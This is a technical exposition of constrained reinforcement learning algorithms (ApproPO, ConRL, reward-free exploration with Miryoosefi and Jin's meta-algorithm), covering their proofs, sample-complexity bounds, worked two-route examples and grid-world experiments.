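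In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues run a standard learning algorithm until its average total over the last n episodes rises above a threshold slightly below zero, then use the average measurements from those episodes as ẑₜ. They also cache every policy they find, with its estimated measurements. Checking whether a cached policy is good enough for new weights takes one inner product. If none is good enough, training continues from the best one. In the two-route example, the cache would be complete after round 4 and the solver would never run again. When a designer uses binary search to maximise reward, the cache also carries over from one reward threshold to the next. If training goes on too long without success, the program reports that the problem is "empirically infeasible". Unlike the weights in the example, this result doesn't prove that the problem is infeasible, because the learning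 algorithm may simply have failed.

### The Mars rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid world in which a rover must travel from one corner to the opposite one without hitting rocks. A random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.05. An episode ends when the rover hits a rock, reaches the goal or has taken 300 steps. Each step gives a small negative reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

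They compared it with reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2019. RCPO subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and trains one policy on the difference, slowly adjusting the weight during training. It handles only upper limits on individual costs. Both methods used the same actor-critic learner with the same settings. They chose the best learning rate for each method's weights from a grid of powers of ten.

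RCPO maximised reward while keeping the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. ApproPO had the same limit and also had to reach a reward of at least −0.17. A second version of ApproPO also required the distribution of visited cells to lie within Euclidean distance 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the upper-right triangle of the grid, which raised the number of measurements from 2 to 66. Over 25 runs, both versions satisfied the safety limit and came close to RCPO's reward after a similar number of samples, about 8,000 environment steps. The second version also spread its visits more widely, a requirement that RCPO cannot express.

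This is evidence that the method works with a neural network as the policy and that the diversity constraint has some effect, but it is not much evidence about efficiency. The reward threshold of −0.17 is just below what RCPO had achieved, so ApproPO was given a target known to be achievable. The weights were learned by gradient descent with momentum, which the theorem does not cover. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Miryoosefi and colleagues objected that ApproPO does much more computation than RCPO for the same number of episodes. Another reviewer found the experiments "a bit limited" because they used one small domain and one baseline, but was no longer worried about running time after the authors replied. According to the published version, almost all the time is spent in the solver, because there are at most 66 weights and each policy network has 8,704 parameters.

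### Solver errors, samples and the average policy

The terms ε₀ and 2ε₁ do not shrink as T grows. When the states fit in a small table, a solver can make ε₀ arbitrarily small. For a neural network trained by policy gradients, ε₀ is unknown, and if the solver is stuck in the same poor optimum for many weight vectors, more rounds will not help.

The solver need not be accurate to within ε₀ in every round. The proof adds up its errors over all rounds, so ε₀ can be their average, and the effect of a few bad rounds shrinks as T grows. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for Blackwell's strategy, where the bound 2L/√T grows only by a factor of √(1 + 2m) if the player's answer falls on the wrong side of the plane in m rounds. ApproPO's output can also be checked without trusting the solver. The average of the estimates ẑₜ lies within ε₁ of the true measurement vector of μ̄, so its distance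 from C shows, to within ε₁, whether the mixture complies. A bad solver can still prevent ApproPO from finding a feasible mixture, but the check will detect an infeasible one as long as the estimates are sound.

T counts calls to the solver, each of which may use thousands of episodes. Estimating to within ε₁ takes on the order of 1/ε₁² episodes per round, and reducing the regret term to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Taken at face value, the bound therefore requires roughly 1/ε⁴ episodes for a total error of ε, not counting those used for training. This count is probably pessimistic, because independent estimation errors tend to cancel over the rounds, whereas the bound treats them as all having the same direction. The theorem by itself gives no sample complexity, because it assumes that the solver can already explore. The optimistic algorithms in the next section provide that exploration.

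Finally, the guarantee covers only the mixture μ̄. In the two-route run, every individual policy, including the last, breaks a requirement. The NeurIPS reviewer who found the experiments of Miryoosefi and colleagues limited also called a mixed policy "not very convenient to apply in practice". However, d + 1 policies are enough to reproduce any average of d measurements, so a small linear program over the stored estimates can cut the list of policies to 3 in the two-route setting and to 67 with the diversity constraint. The theorem also places no limit on what happens during training, so a solver that learns about rocks by hitting them may hit many before it returns its first policy.

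### Faster rates and weaker solvers

The 1/√T rate comes from the reduction to no-regret learning, and the underlying problem may be easier. In *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) construct a game in which the gap between the original problem and its reduction is as wide as possible. The player has a set of actions that carry regret constraints and one that carries none. Always playing the unconstrained action keeps the payoff in the target from the first round, but the reduction still leaves the weight learner with a prediction problem in which worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to √T. They also give a reduction that preserves the rate, but it leads to a broader kind of regret, which compares the learner with altered versions of its own actions, including alterations that fall outside the permitted set.

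The convergence rate also depends on the shape of the target set. Shimkin shows that Blackwell's original strategy approaches a set with a smooth boundary at a rate of order (log T)/T. A ball around an expert's behaviour has such a boundary, unlike a set defined by several separate limits, which has corners. For feasible problems, replacing gradient descent in ApproPO with Blackwell's choice of direction could therefore improve the bound for imitation constraints, provided that errors in the solver and the estimates are small enough not to hide the improvement.

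Other recent work changes how the player picks a direction. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) obtains the separating plane from an auxiliary minimax game instead of from the nearest point of the target. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, let the player forecast the opponent's next move and reply to the forecast. Their forecasts of d yes-or-no events reach an average calibration error of ε (the gap between predicted and observed frequencies) within d^O(1/ε) rounds, where earlier guarantees needed exponentially many rounds in d. This gives the best dependence on d so far for certain approachability problems with many dimensions and a fixed accuracy. The gain applies to games against an unpredictable opponent. A fixed MDP has no such opponent to forecast, and ApproPO's bound had no exponential dependence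 on d to remove.

ApproPO assumes a solver with additive error ε₀, but for many hard planning problems the best efficient algorithms only come within a constant factor of the optimum. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, show that the original target may then be out of reach. In their example, the player's set is the interval from 1 to α, the payoff is the pair (x, 1), and the target is the single point (1, 1). A solver that always returns α is within a factor α of optimal, but a player who relies on it can reach neither (1, 1) nor its scaled copy (α, α).

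When all coordinates are non-negative costs, the player can still approach the set of vectors that are no higher in any coordinate than some point of the target scaled up by α. Garber and Massalha achieve this at the rate 1/√T, with on the order of T² solver calls. In the two-route example, the limits are harm of at most 0.2 and reward of at least 0.5, and the reward limit can be rewritten as a shortfall (1 − reward) of at most 0.5. A solver that is only within a factor of α = 1.5 of optimal would loosen the guarantee to harm of at most 0.3 and a shortfall of at most 0.75, which means a reward of at least 0.25.

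## Learning an unknown environment by optimism

ApproPO relies on its solver to explore, whereas ConRL, the algorithm of Brantley and colleagues, has exploration built in. It keeps running estimates of the environment and shifts them in the agent's favour wherever data are scarce. Before each episode it computes the best constrained policy for the shifted model. Because the agent overrates actions it has rarely tried, it tries them, and the new data then correct its estimates. This principle, known as optimism under uncertainty, is standard for problems with a single reward.

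The setting is episodic, with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and d costs. The expected total of cost i over an episode must be at most τᵢ. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at every step.

### The exploration bonus and the planning program

Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s before episode k, counted as 1 if it never has. Averaging past observations gives an estimated reward r̂(s, a), estimated costs ĉᵢ(s, a) and estimated transition probabilities p̂(s′ | s, a). ConRL then computes the exploration bonus

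b(s, a) = min { 2H, H √( 2 ln(8SAH(d + 1)k²/δ) / N(s, a) ) },

where δ is a small failure probability chosen by the designer. The bonus shrinks as 1/√N, like the error of an average. The algorithm adds it to the estimated reward and subtracts it from every estimated cost. It leaves p̂ alone. In terms of the occupancy measure qₕ(s, a), the planning program is

maximise Σ qₕ(s, a) (r̂(s, a) + b(s, a))
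subject to Σ qₕ(s, a) (ĉᵢ(s, a) − b(s, a)) ≤ τᵢ for each i, and the flow equations with p̂ in place of p.

This is the linear program for a known CMDP with different numbers. The agent follows the resulting policy for one episode, updates its statistics and solves the program again.

Subtracting the bonus from the costs may look reckless. A planner that added it instead would rule out every action with little data behind it, and so might never learn that an action is harmless. But optimism about costs makes the agent overspend while it learns. In the two-route example, where the fast route has harm 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, suppose the agent has taken both routes equally often and its estimates happen to be exactly right. For δ = 0.05 the program then gives:

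| Times each route taken | Bonus | Share of fast route | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 45% | 0.22 |

Until the bonus falls below 0.3, the constraint does not restrict the program's solution. After that, the agent exceeds the limit by exactly the bonus.

### From regret to Bellman errors

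The proof has to bound both the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost, and it reduces them to the same kind of error.

It begins with the constrained optimum π* and its values V*(s′) in the real environment, meaning the expected reward still to come from each state. With high probability, the bonus covers the combined effect of a wrong reward estimate and wrong transition probabilities on these values:

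| r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σ (p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) V*(s′) | ≤ b(s, a).

The values V* are unknown, but they are fixed numbers that do not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. By this inequality, an average of N independent draws from a range of length H rarely differs from its mean by much more than H/√N. The proof needs this bound to hold for every state, action, step, cost and episode at once, so the product of their counts appears inside the logarithm.

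Working backwards from the last step, one can now show that the model gives π* at least its true reward and at most its true costs. So π* satisfies the constraints of the planning program. The policy πₖ that the program selects must have at least as high a planned reward, which is at least V*, the optimal expected reward. Write V and Cᵢ for a policy's true reward and costs, and Ṽ and C̃ᵢ for the planned ones. Then

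V* − V(πₖ) ≤ Ṽ(πₖ) − V(πₖ),
Cᵢ(πₖ) − τᵢ ≤ Cᵢ(πₖ) − C̃ᵢ(πₖ).

The second line holds because the planned cost of πₖ is within the limit. Both right-hand sides measure only the model's error on the policy the agent has just run, and do not involve the unknown optimum. The argument does not use the Slater margin ρ, since π* itself keeps the program feasible.

The remaining step splits the model's error into contributions from single steps. The Bellman error at step h is the difference between the planned total from (s, a) onwards and the total that would result if the real environment governed that one step and the model governed all later ones:

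Bellₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + b(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σ (p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) Ṽₕ₊₁(s′),

where Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) is the planned total for πₖ from the next state. Replace the model by the real environment at step 1, then at step 2, and so on to step H. Each replacement changes the expected total by the expected Bellman error at that step. After H replacements nothing of the model remains, so Ṽ(πₖ) − V(πₖ) equals the expected sum of Bellman errors along an episode that πₖ plays in the real environment. Costs have Bellman errors of their own and obey the same identity, which goes by the name of the simulation lemma.

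The expectation is over states that the agent actually visits. A wrong estimate therefore adds to the regret of episode k only when πₖ enters the region where the estimate is wrong, and the visit also produces data that reduce the error.

Brantley and colleagues state their guarantee for the weak violation, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it. The same bound holds for the strong violation, because their proof bounds each episode's excess separately by a sum of absolute Bellman errors, which is never negative.

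### Why constraints cost a factor of √S

The formula for the Bellman errors contains the planned values Ṽ, which the algorithm computed from the same data as p̂. Hoeffding's inequality needs a function chosen independently of the data, so it can't be applied directly to bound these errors.

For problems without constraints, Azar, Osband and Munos found a way round this in 2017 that keeps the dependence on the number of states at √S. Brantley and colleagues explain that it relies on the optimal policy being optimal from every state, which a constrained optimum need not be. Suppose a fair coin places the agent in one of two towns, each with a safe and a fast route. In both towns, the safe route has reward 0.2 and no harm, and the fast route has harm 0.5. The fast route's reward is 0.6 in the first town and 1 in the second. If expected harm is limited to 0.2, the optimal policy takes the fast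 route 80% of the time in the second town and never in the first, where it gets 0.2. A policy that instead takes the fast route 80% of the time in the first town and never in the second also meets the limit. It gets 0.52 from the first town, more than the optimal policy does there, although its expected reward overall is lower.

Brantley and colleagues instead bound the error for every value function that the planner might produce. They lay a grid of spacing ε over all vectors of S values between −2H² and 2H², apply Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point, and use the point nearest to Ṽ. The grid has about (2H²/ε)^S points. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, and the logarithm is proportional to S. Each Bellman error is therefore at most of order H²√(S/N), with the extra √S arising because Ṽ is not known in advance.

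Adding up the errors gives the rate. A pair that the agent visits n times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. Over k episodes there are kH visits to share among SA pairs. The total is largest when they are spread evenly, and is then 2√(SAkH). Multiplying by H²√S and dividing by k shows that average regret and average violation are both of order

H²·⁵ S √A / √k,

up to logarithmic factors. A second term, of order S¹·⁵AH³/k, comes mainly from early visits, because the algorithm updates its counts only between episodes. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ, and it applies after any number of episodes, so the designer need not fix the length of training in advance.

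In the version that Brantley and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2020, the leading term had H¹·⁵ instead of H²·⁵. Yufeng Zhang found an error in the proofs, and the 2021 version corrects the dependence on H. In the corrected proof, planned totals can reach 2H² in size because a bonus of up to 2H can apply at each of H steps. The correction multiplies the regret bound by H and the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy by H², or by 30 and 900 for episodes of 30 steps.

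The bound describes how errors shrink but is far too large to predict their actual size. In a grid with 64 cells, four actions and 30 steps, the leading term, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 630,000/√k. It falls to 3, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, only after 44 billion episodes.

### Concave rewards and convex constraints

The same method extends to maximising a concave function f of the expected total reward subject to g ≤ 0, where g is a convex function of the vector of expected total costs. When g is the distance to a convex target set C, the constraint is the same as in the feasibility problem, but the agent also has an objective to maximise.

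A fixed bonus no longer works, because a lower cost is not always better, and so neither subtracting nor adding the bonus is always optimistic. Suppose a car's average speed u over an episode must stay within 0.1 of an expert's speed of 0.5, so that g(u) = |u − 0.5| − 0.1. If the algorithm subtracts a bonus of 0.2, a policy that matches the expert perfectly appears to drive at 0.3, and the program rejects it. Adding the bonus makes the same policy appear too fast.

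The planner therefore chooses the estimates together with the policy. For each state and action, it may use any cost between ĉᵢ − b and ĉᵢ + b and any reward between r̂ − b and r̂ + b. Brantley and colleagues describe this as merging the choice of bonus and the planning into one convex program. The program can be written in convex form even though it multiplies unknown frequencies by unknown costs. For a fixed policy, the planned total of cost i can be any number between Σ qₕ(ĉᵢ − b) and Σ qₕ(ĉᵢ + b). Both ends are linear in the occupancy measure, so the planner can choose the d totals directly, subject to linear limits and the convex condition g ≤ 0.

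The proof again needs the true optimum π* to be feasible in this program. In a bandit problem, where each episode is a single choice with no transitions, this follows immediately because the true costs lie inside the intervals and the planner may select them. This argument fails over several steps because the estimated transitions lead π* to different states, so its planned total costs would be wrong even with the true cost of each step.

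Brantley and colleagues solve the problem with the intermediate value theorem, which they call the mean-value theorem. When every cost is set to ĉᵢ + αb, the planned total of π* is no higher than the true total at α = −1 and no lower at α = 1, by the earlier backward argument. The planned total changes continuously with α, so it equals the true total for some α in between. For instance, if the optimum really drives at 0.45 and the model allows 0.40 to 0.60, α = −0.5 gives 0.45. Each cost gets its own α, chosen so that π* has its true cost vector inside the wrong model. Since g of that vector is at most 0, π* is feasible. The same argument for rewards shows that the program's objective is at least the true optimum.

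The rest of the proof carries over if f and g are L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most L times as much. Average regret is then at most L times the bound for the linear case, and average violation is at most Ld times that bound. The factor d appears because Brantley and colleagues measure changes in the cost vector by the sum of its coordinates' changes, and each of the d coordinates contributes an error. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called this dependence "rather loose" compared with earlier results for bandits. For a Euclidean distance, the factor d can be reduced to √d, since d errors of size e form a vector of length at most √d · e. For a constraint on visits to 64 cells, the factor would then be 8 instead of 64.

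The theorem bounds g at the average cost vector over all episodes. By convexity, this value is never more than the average of g over the episodes, and it can be much less. For example, suppose a car must match an expert's speed of 0.5. If it drives at 0.1 in half the episodes and at 0.9 in the other half, its average speed satisfies the constraint, but its speed is off by 0.4 in every episode. A designer who cares about each episode's policy therefore needs a bound on the average of g. The proof also provides this bound, because the decomposition into Bellman errors bounds g in each episode before averaging.

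### Cheung's method for a single long run

The closest predecessor of ConRL is TFW-UCRL2, which Cheung (2019) proposed in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* for an agent that never restarts. It maximises a concave function of the average outcome vector over one run of T steps. This function can include a constraint as a penalty when the average falls outside a target set.

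Without restarts, mixing wastes steps. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019), a preprint, gives an example with several rooms around a hub, where the agent should spend an equal share of its time in each room. To change rooms it must cross the hub, where it earns nothing. Moving too often wastes steps in the hub, and moving too rarely lets the shares drift out of balance. The two losses are similar when the agent moves about √T times in T steps. No stationary policy achieves this, because such a policy either never leaves one room or leaves with a fixed probability, in which case it spends a fixed share of its time in the hub however long the run.

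TFW-UCRL2 turns the objective into a scalar reward by taking its gradient at the average outcome so far, so a room the agent has neglected gives more reward. An optimistic planner finds a good stationary policy for that reward. The gradient changes as the average moves, but the agent keeps its policy until the accumulated change passes a threshold or the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. This delay limits how often the agent crosses between rooms. Cheung proves that the average shortfall shrinks as 1/√T for smooth objectives and as 1/T^(1/3) for objectives with kinks.

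These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the bounds grow with the number of steps this takes. A rover that stays wrecked after a crash violates the assumption. ConRL does not need it, because each new episode returns the agent to the start and lets it change policies freely. Cheung's bound grows with the number of states S only as √S when each action can lead to only a few states, but as S, like ConRL's, when any state can follow any other.

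### Hard budgets

So far the limits have applied to expected totals. In the knapsack setting, each resource i, such as fuel or advertising money, has a budget Bᵢ for all K episodes together, and the learner must not exceed this budget during training. At the start of an episode, the learner may play a null action, which yields no reward and consumes nothing.

ConRL only needs to tighten its per-episode limit from Bᵢ/K to (1 − ε)Bᵢ/K. Let R be the basic setting's bound on both total regret and total overspending, which grows as √K. Actual consumption is then at most (1 − ε)Bᵢ + R, which is within every budget if ε = R/B, where B is the smallest budget. The tightened program remains feasible because the learner can follow the old optimum with probability 1 − ε and play the null action otherwise, which loses at most εH of reward per episode. Average regret is then at most 2HR/B, and with high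 probability the learner exceeds no budget.

Suppose the two-route agent has 10,000 episodes, a total harm budget of 2,000, and an R of 200. Then ε is 0.1, and the planner aims for a harm of 0.18 per episode instead of 0.2. The best mixture takes the fast route 36% of the time and earns 0.488, compared with 0.52 without the safety margin.

The benchmark is the best policy that meets the budgets in expectation. It earns at least as much as any policy that reacts to past spending and never exceeds a budget. For any such reactive policy, there is a policy that ignores past spending but has the same average visit frequencies, so it meets the budgets in expectation and earns the same average reward per episode. The guarantee therefore also applies when the algorithm is compared with reactive policies.

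The regret bound is useful when the smallest budget is much larger than R, so budgets can be as small as order √K, up to other factors. Brantley and colleagues give the corresponding order for Cheung's earlier work as K^(2/3). For K = 1,000,000 episodes, these orders are 1,000 and 10,000. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, because Cheung treats one long run under a reachability assumption. His preprint takes budgets proportional to the run's length, T, and proves total regret of order T^(2/3).

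Constants matter more here than in the basic setting, since the algorithm needs the value of R to set ε. In the 64-cell grid, R would be at least 630,000√K. Consumption cannot exceed KH, so a budget above KH restricts nothing, and KH exceeds R only after some 440 million episodes. A practitioner would have to choose ε from experience, without the theorem's guarantee.

### Experiments on Mars rover and Box

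Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL on two grid worlds with 30-step episodes, in which a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.1. In their version of the Mars rover task, a rover that crashes stays on the rock for the rest of the episode. In Box, the agent pushes a box to a goal and incurs a cost whenever the box is in a corner.

Their planner adjusted a weight on each cost against a best-responding agent, as in ApproPO's game, but did so inside the learned model instead of solving the linear program. The best response came from either exact value iteration or an actor-critic learner trained on simulated episodes. ApproPO and RCPO used the same actor-critic learner on real episodes. ApproPO also had to reach a minimum reward of 0.3 for the rover and 0.1 for Box.

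Over 10 runs, both versions of ConRL solved the tasks in far fewer episodes than ApproPO and RCPO, and consumed substantially less in total. They also beat TFW-UCRL2 by a wide margin on the rover task. To make this comparison, Brantley and colleagues connected the terminal states to the start, which made the task a single continuous run. They left out the Box task because its larger state space made TFW-UCRL2 too slow to run.

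The results favour learning a model when real episodes are hard to collect, but they are weaker evidence for the bonus, because ApproPO and RCPO had neither and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The tasks also leave most of the theory untested. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Brantley and colleagues pointed out that both tasks have linear constraints and that no experiment covers the knapsack setting. Another suggested proving a regret bound for the price-adjusting planner, since it is much more practical than the planner in the theorems.

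An algorithm can consume less during training and still violate the constraints. Brantley and colleagues warn that any method that explores without data from another source "will inevitably violate constraints sometimes in order to learn". They consider this acceptable for an advertiser who exhausts a monthly budget, but not without careful review for drug recommendations or self-driving cars. The bonus makes the problem worst at the start. Before the first episode, it is at its maximum of 2H for every action, so all planned costs are negative and the program plans as if even the most dangerous action had no cost. Algorithms that aim for zero violation must start from a policy already known to be safe. For ConRL, Brantley and colleagues suggest priming the learner with data collected in advance, even if collecting it is expensive, so that the dangerous actions already have small bonuses when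 training begins.

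## Exploring first and imposing the constraint afterwards

An algorithm can also collect all its data in advance. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) let the agent explore the environment before it has any goal. The algorithm then imposes the constraint by playing a game between weights and policies, as ApproPO does. Because the exploration doesn't depend on the constraint and the game requires no new data, a designer can take both parts from existing work and improve each separately.

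### Reward-free exploration

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem of exploring before a reward is specified. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and records states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It is given a reward function and must use the records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. With high probability, this must work for all reward functions at once, including those chosen after looking at the data. Designers who adjust a reward by trial and error would otherwise have to collect new data after each adjustment.

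An agent that acts at random can take exponentially long to reach some states, so the algorithm of Jin and colleagues trains policies to reach each one. For each state s and step h, it gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise, runs an ordinary learning algorithm on that reward, and adds the resulting policies to a pool. The agent then draws a policy from the pool for each further episode, and the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from these episodes.

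Some states are almost unreachable under any policy, so data on them remain scarce. The algorithm can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such state-step pairs, and the agent can earn at most H in reward from each one onward, so ignoring them all changes an expected total by at most ε/2. For every other pair, the pool reaches each action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any single policy could.

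Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that preparing for every possible reward takes at least order S²AH³/ε² episodes in the worst case when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. An algorithm by Ménard and others matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. With one reward known in advance, the corresponding lower bound is SAH³/ε², smaller by a factor of S.

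### From arbitrary rewards to d measurements

A constrained problem lies between these two cases. Miryoosefi and Jin assume that each step returns a vector z of d measurements, with length at most 1. A weight vector θ, also of length at most 1, turns z into the scalar reward θ · z. They require that, for all such θ simultaneously, the planner find a policy within ε of the best.

There are infinitely many of these rewards, but each is determined by d numbers, the weights θ. Moving θ a small distance changes any policy's expected total reward by at most H times that distance, so the proof only has to check a fine grid of weights. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to d, so the sample bound contains a factor of d instead of the factor of S required for arbitrary rewards. When d exceeds S, the proof can use S instead, so the factor is min{d, S}.

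Unlike ConRL's proof, the proof here can rely on the best policy being optimal from every state, because each planning problem is an ordinary MDP without constraints.

To explore, Miryoosefi and Jin use VI-Zero, which Liu and others proposed in 2020. It resembles ConRL with every reward set to zero, leaving only the exploration bonus. In each episode, the agent follows the policy with the largest planned total bonus, which leads it where its model is least reliable. At the end, the algorithm keeps the model from the episode in which this total was lowest.

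### The distance to any convex set

The game needs a formula for the distance between a measurement vector x and the target set C. ApproPO's formula works only for cones, so Miryoosefi and Jin use the general one that Shimkin also used. With the support function h(θ), the largest value of θ · x′ over all x′ in C, it reads

dist(x, C) = max of θ · x − h(θ) over all θ of length at most 1.

To derive this, let p be the point of C nearest to x. Since p is in C, h(θ) is at least θ · p. Hence

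θ · x − h(θ) ≤ θ · (x − p) ≤ ‖x − p‖,

so no θ gives more than the distance. If x is outside C, take θ to be the vector x − p scaled to length 1. All of C lies on the far side of the plane through p perpendicular to this direction, so h(θ) equals θ · p and both inequalities become equalities. If x is inside C, θ = 0 gives the correct distance of zero.

Suppose a car's average speed must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but its actual average is 0.9. For θ = 1, the support function is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. For θ = −1, the formula gives −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5. The maximum is 0.3, which is the distance from 0.9 to the permitted range.

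Unlike the cone construction, this formula needs no extra coordinate and does not distort distances. It requires the learner to find the point of C farthest in direction θ, whereas ApproPO finds the point nearest to a given vector. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* that finding the nearest point can require a quadratic program, while a linear program is enough to find the farthest point of a polyhedron. If C is unbounded, as it is when the only constraints are upper limits, h is infinite in some directions. The designer then has to exclude those directions or restrict C to the range of possible totals.

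### The meta-algorithm

After the exploration phase, the algorithm of Miryoosefi and Jin runs T rounds with three steps each.

- Plan for the reward −θₜ · z, using the stored data. The result is a policy πₜ.
- Run πₜ for one real episode and record the total measurements v̂ₜ.
- Move the weights to θₜ₊₁ = the projection onto the unit ball of θₜ + ηₜ(v̂ₜ − xₜ), where xₜ is the point of C with the largest θₜ · x and ηₜ = 1/(H√t).

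The output is the mixed policy μ̄ that draws uniformly from π₁, …, π_T. Let v again be the smallest distance from C that any mixed policy can achieve. The proof follows ApproPO's, with h(θ) subtracted from each payoff, and gives

dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ v + ε/2 + Regret/T + 2 · noise,

where ε/2 is the planner's error and the noise comes from the test episodes. A perfect planner would bring each round's payoff θₜ · z̄(πₜ) − h(θₜ) down to at most v, because a policy at distance v from C scores at most v under any weights.

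The proof only needs the errors v̂ₜ − z̄(πₜ) to average out over all rounds, even though a single episode gives a very poor estimate of a policy's expected measurements. The errors average out at the rate H/√T because each has mean zero given the past. They enter the proof twice, as the estimation error did for ApproPO. The second time, they are multiplied by weights θₜ that change from round to round, so the published proof's bound on the average error vector does not apply. The result still holds because θₜ is already fixed when episode t begins, so the products θₜ · (v̂ₜ − z̄(πₜ)) also have mean zero.

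The average regret is also of order H/√T, so order H²/ε² rounds are enough, up to a logarithm. For 30-step episodes and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 90,000 test episodes. Taken at face value, ApproPO's theorem needed order 1/ε⁴ episodes for estimation alone, because it assumed an accurate estimate in every round. Planning uses computing time but no further data. The constraint therefore adds few samples, because the exploration phase has already collected enough data to plan for every θ that could arise in the game.

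The definition of reward-free exploration guarantees only good policies, not accurate predictions of the measurements they will produce, so the algorithm needs test episodes.

### From a feasibility solver to a constrained optimiser

So far the algorithm finds a policy near C but does not minimise a cost or maximise a reward within it. Miryoosefi and colleagues had suggested binary search for this, and Miryoosefi and Jin prove that it works with approximate solvers. They append the cost to the measurement vector as one more coordinate. If the total cost lies between 0 and H, the search starts at the midpoint m of that interval. The solver looks for a policy that meets an enlarged target, which combines the original constraint with a cost of at most m. The search then uses on the order of H²/ε² more episodes to estimate that policy's measurements, and accepts m if the estimates lie within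 2ε of the enlarged target. It continues in the lower half of the interval if it accepted m and in the upper half if it did not.

For H = 30 and ε = 0.1, nine halvings shrink the interval below ε. The final policy then has a cost at most 6ε above the constrained optimum and lies within 5ε of C. Running the solver at a sixth of the tolerance brings both errors within ε. The theorem includes a factor of log(1/ε) in the number of samples because the solver may have to start afresh for each midpoint. A reward-free solver can avoid most of these extra samples, because one exploration phase covers all the midpoints.

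One step of the proof fails when a slight violation of the constraint lowers the cost a lot. The step assumes that if m is 3ε below the constrained optimum, every policy is at least 3ε away from the enlarged target. In the two-route example, let the cost be 1 − reward, so that the optimum under the harm limit of 0.2 is 0.48. With ε = 0.05, the midpoint 0.33 is 3ε below that optimum. But the mixture with harm 0.27 and cost 0.37 is only 0.08 from the target, so the search may accept this midpoint and continue below the true optimum. The final guarantee still holds, because the search accepts a midpoint only if it has found a policy within 3ε of the target. However, the search tends to use up its tolerance, because it keeps lowering the cost while the violation is small enough to pass. A designer who cannot accept the extra harm should tighten the limit in advance.

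### How many episodes

With VI-Zero as the solver, the procedure needs on the order of min{d, S} · H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Miryoosefi and Jin also treat linear MDPs, which may have infinitely many states. Each state-action pair has a known vector of d_lin features, and both the next-state probabilities and the measurements are linear in these features. They adapt the exploration method of *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) and obtain a sample complexity of order d_lin³ · H⁶/ε², which does not depend on S or A. They describe this as the first sample-efficient result for constrained problems in linear MDPs.

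The table lists these rates alongside those from their comparison. The last column uses d = 2, H = 30, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, with 10 features for the linear case, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Rate for convex constraints | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ConRL, as Miryoosefi and Jin list it | d²H³S²A/ε² | 4.3 × 10¹¹ |
| ConRL, from the corrected theorem | d²H⁵S²A/ε² | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ |
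| Yu and colleagues | min{d, S} · H³SA/ε² | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, tabular | min{d, S} · H⁴SA/ε² | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, linear | d_lin³ · H⁶/ε² | 7.3 × 10¹³ |

Their ConRL entry has H³, as in the uncorrected version, whereas the corrected bound of Brantley and colleagues implies H⁵. The comparison is also rough because ConRL assumes the same transition probabilities at every step, which makes learning easier, and because the rates assume measurement vectors of length at most 1. If d costs can each reach 1 per step, rescaling them to meet this limit multiplies the tabular rate by d.

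The method of Yu and colleagues, which explores and adjusts the weights at the same time, is faster by a factor of H. Miryoosefi and Jin attribute the gap to an exploration bonus based on estimated variances, which they say cannot be adapted to the reward-free setting. But a different bonus, which shrinks as 1/n after n visits instead of 1/√n, had already closed the gap for arbitrary rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this bonus to Ménard and others. The solver of Ménard and others fits into the meta-algorithm unchanged and gives a bound of order S²AH³/ε² episodes for any convex constraint. With only two measurements, this comes to 1.1 × 10¹¹ episodes, more than with VI-Zero, because the solver is designed to work for every reward.

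On the order of 6.5 × 10¹⁰ episodes are enough in any environment of the given size, but a particular task may need far fewer, for example a grid world where most actions have predictable effects. The hardest environments need at least about 10⁹ episodes, which is the lower bound SAH³/ε² for a single known reward. This bound also applies to constrained problems, because they include the single-reward case. The upper bound is therefore about 60 times the proven minimum, again ignoring constants.

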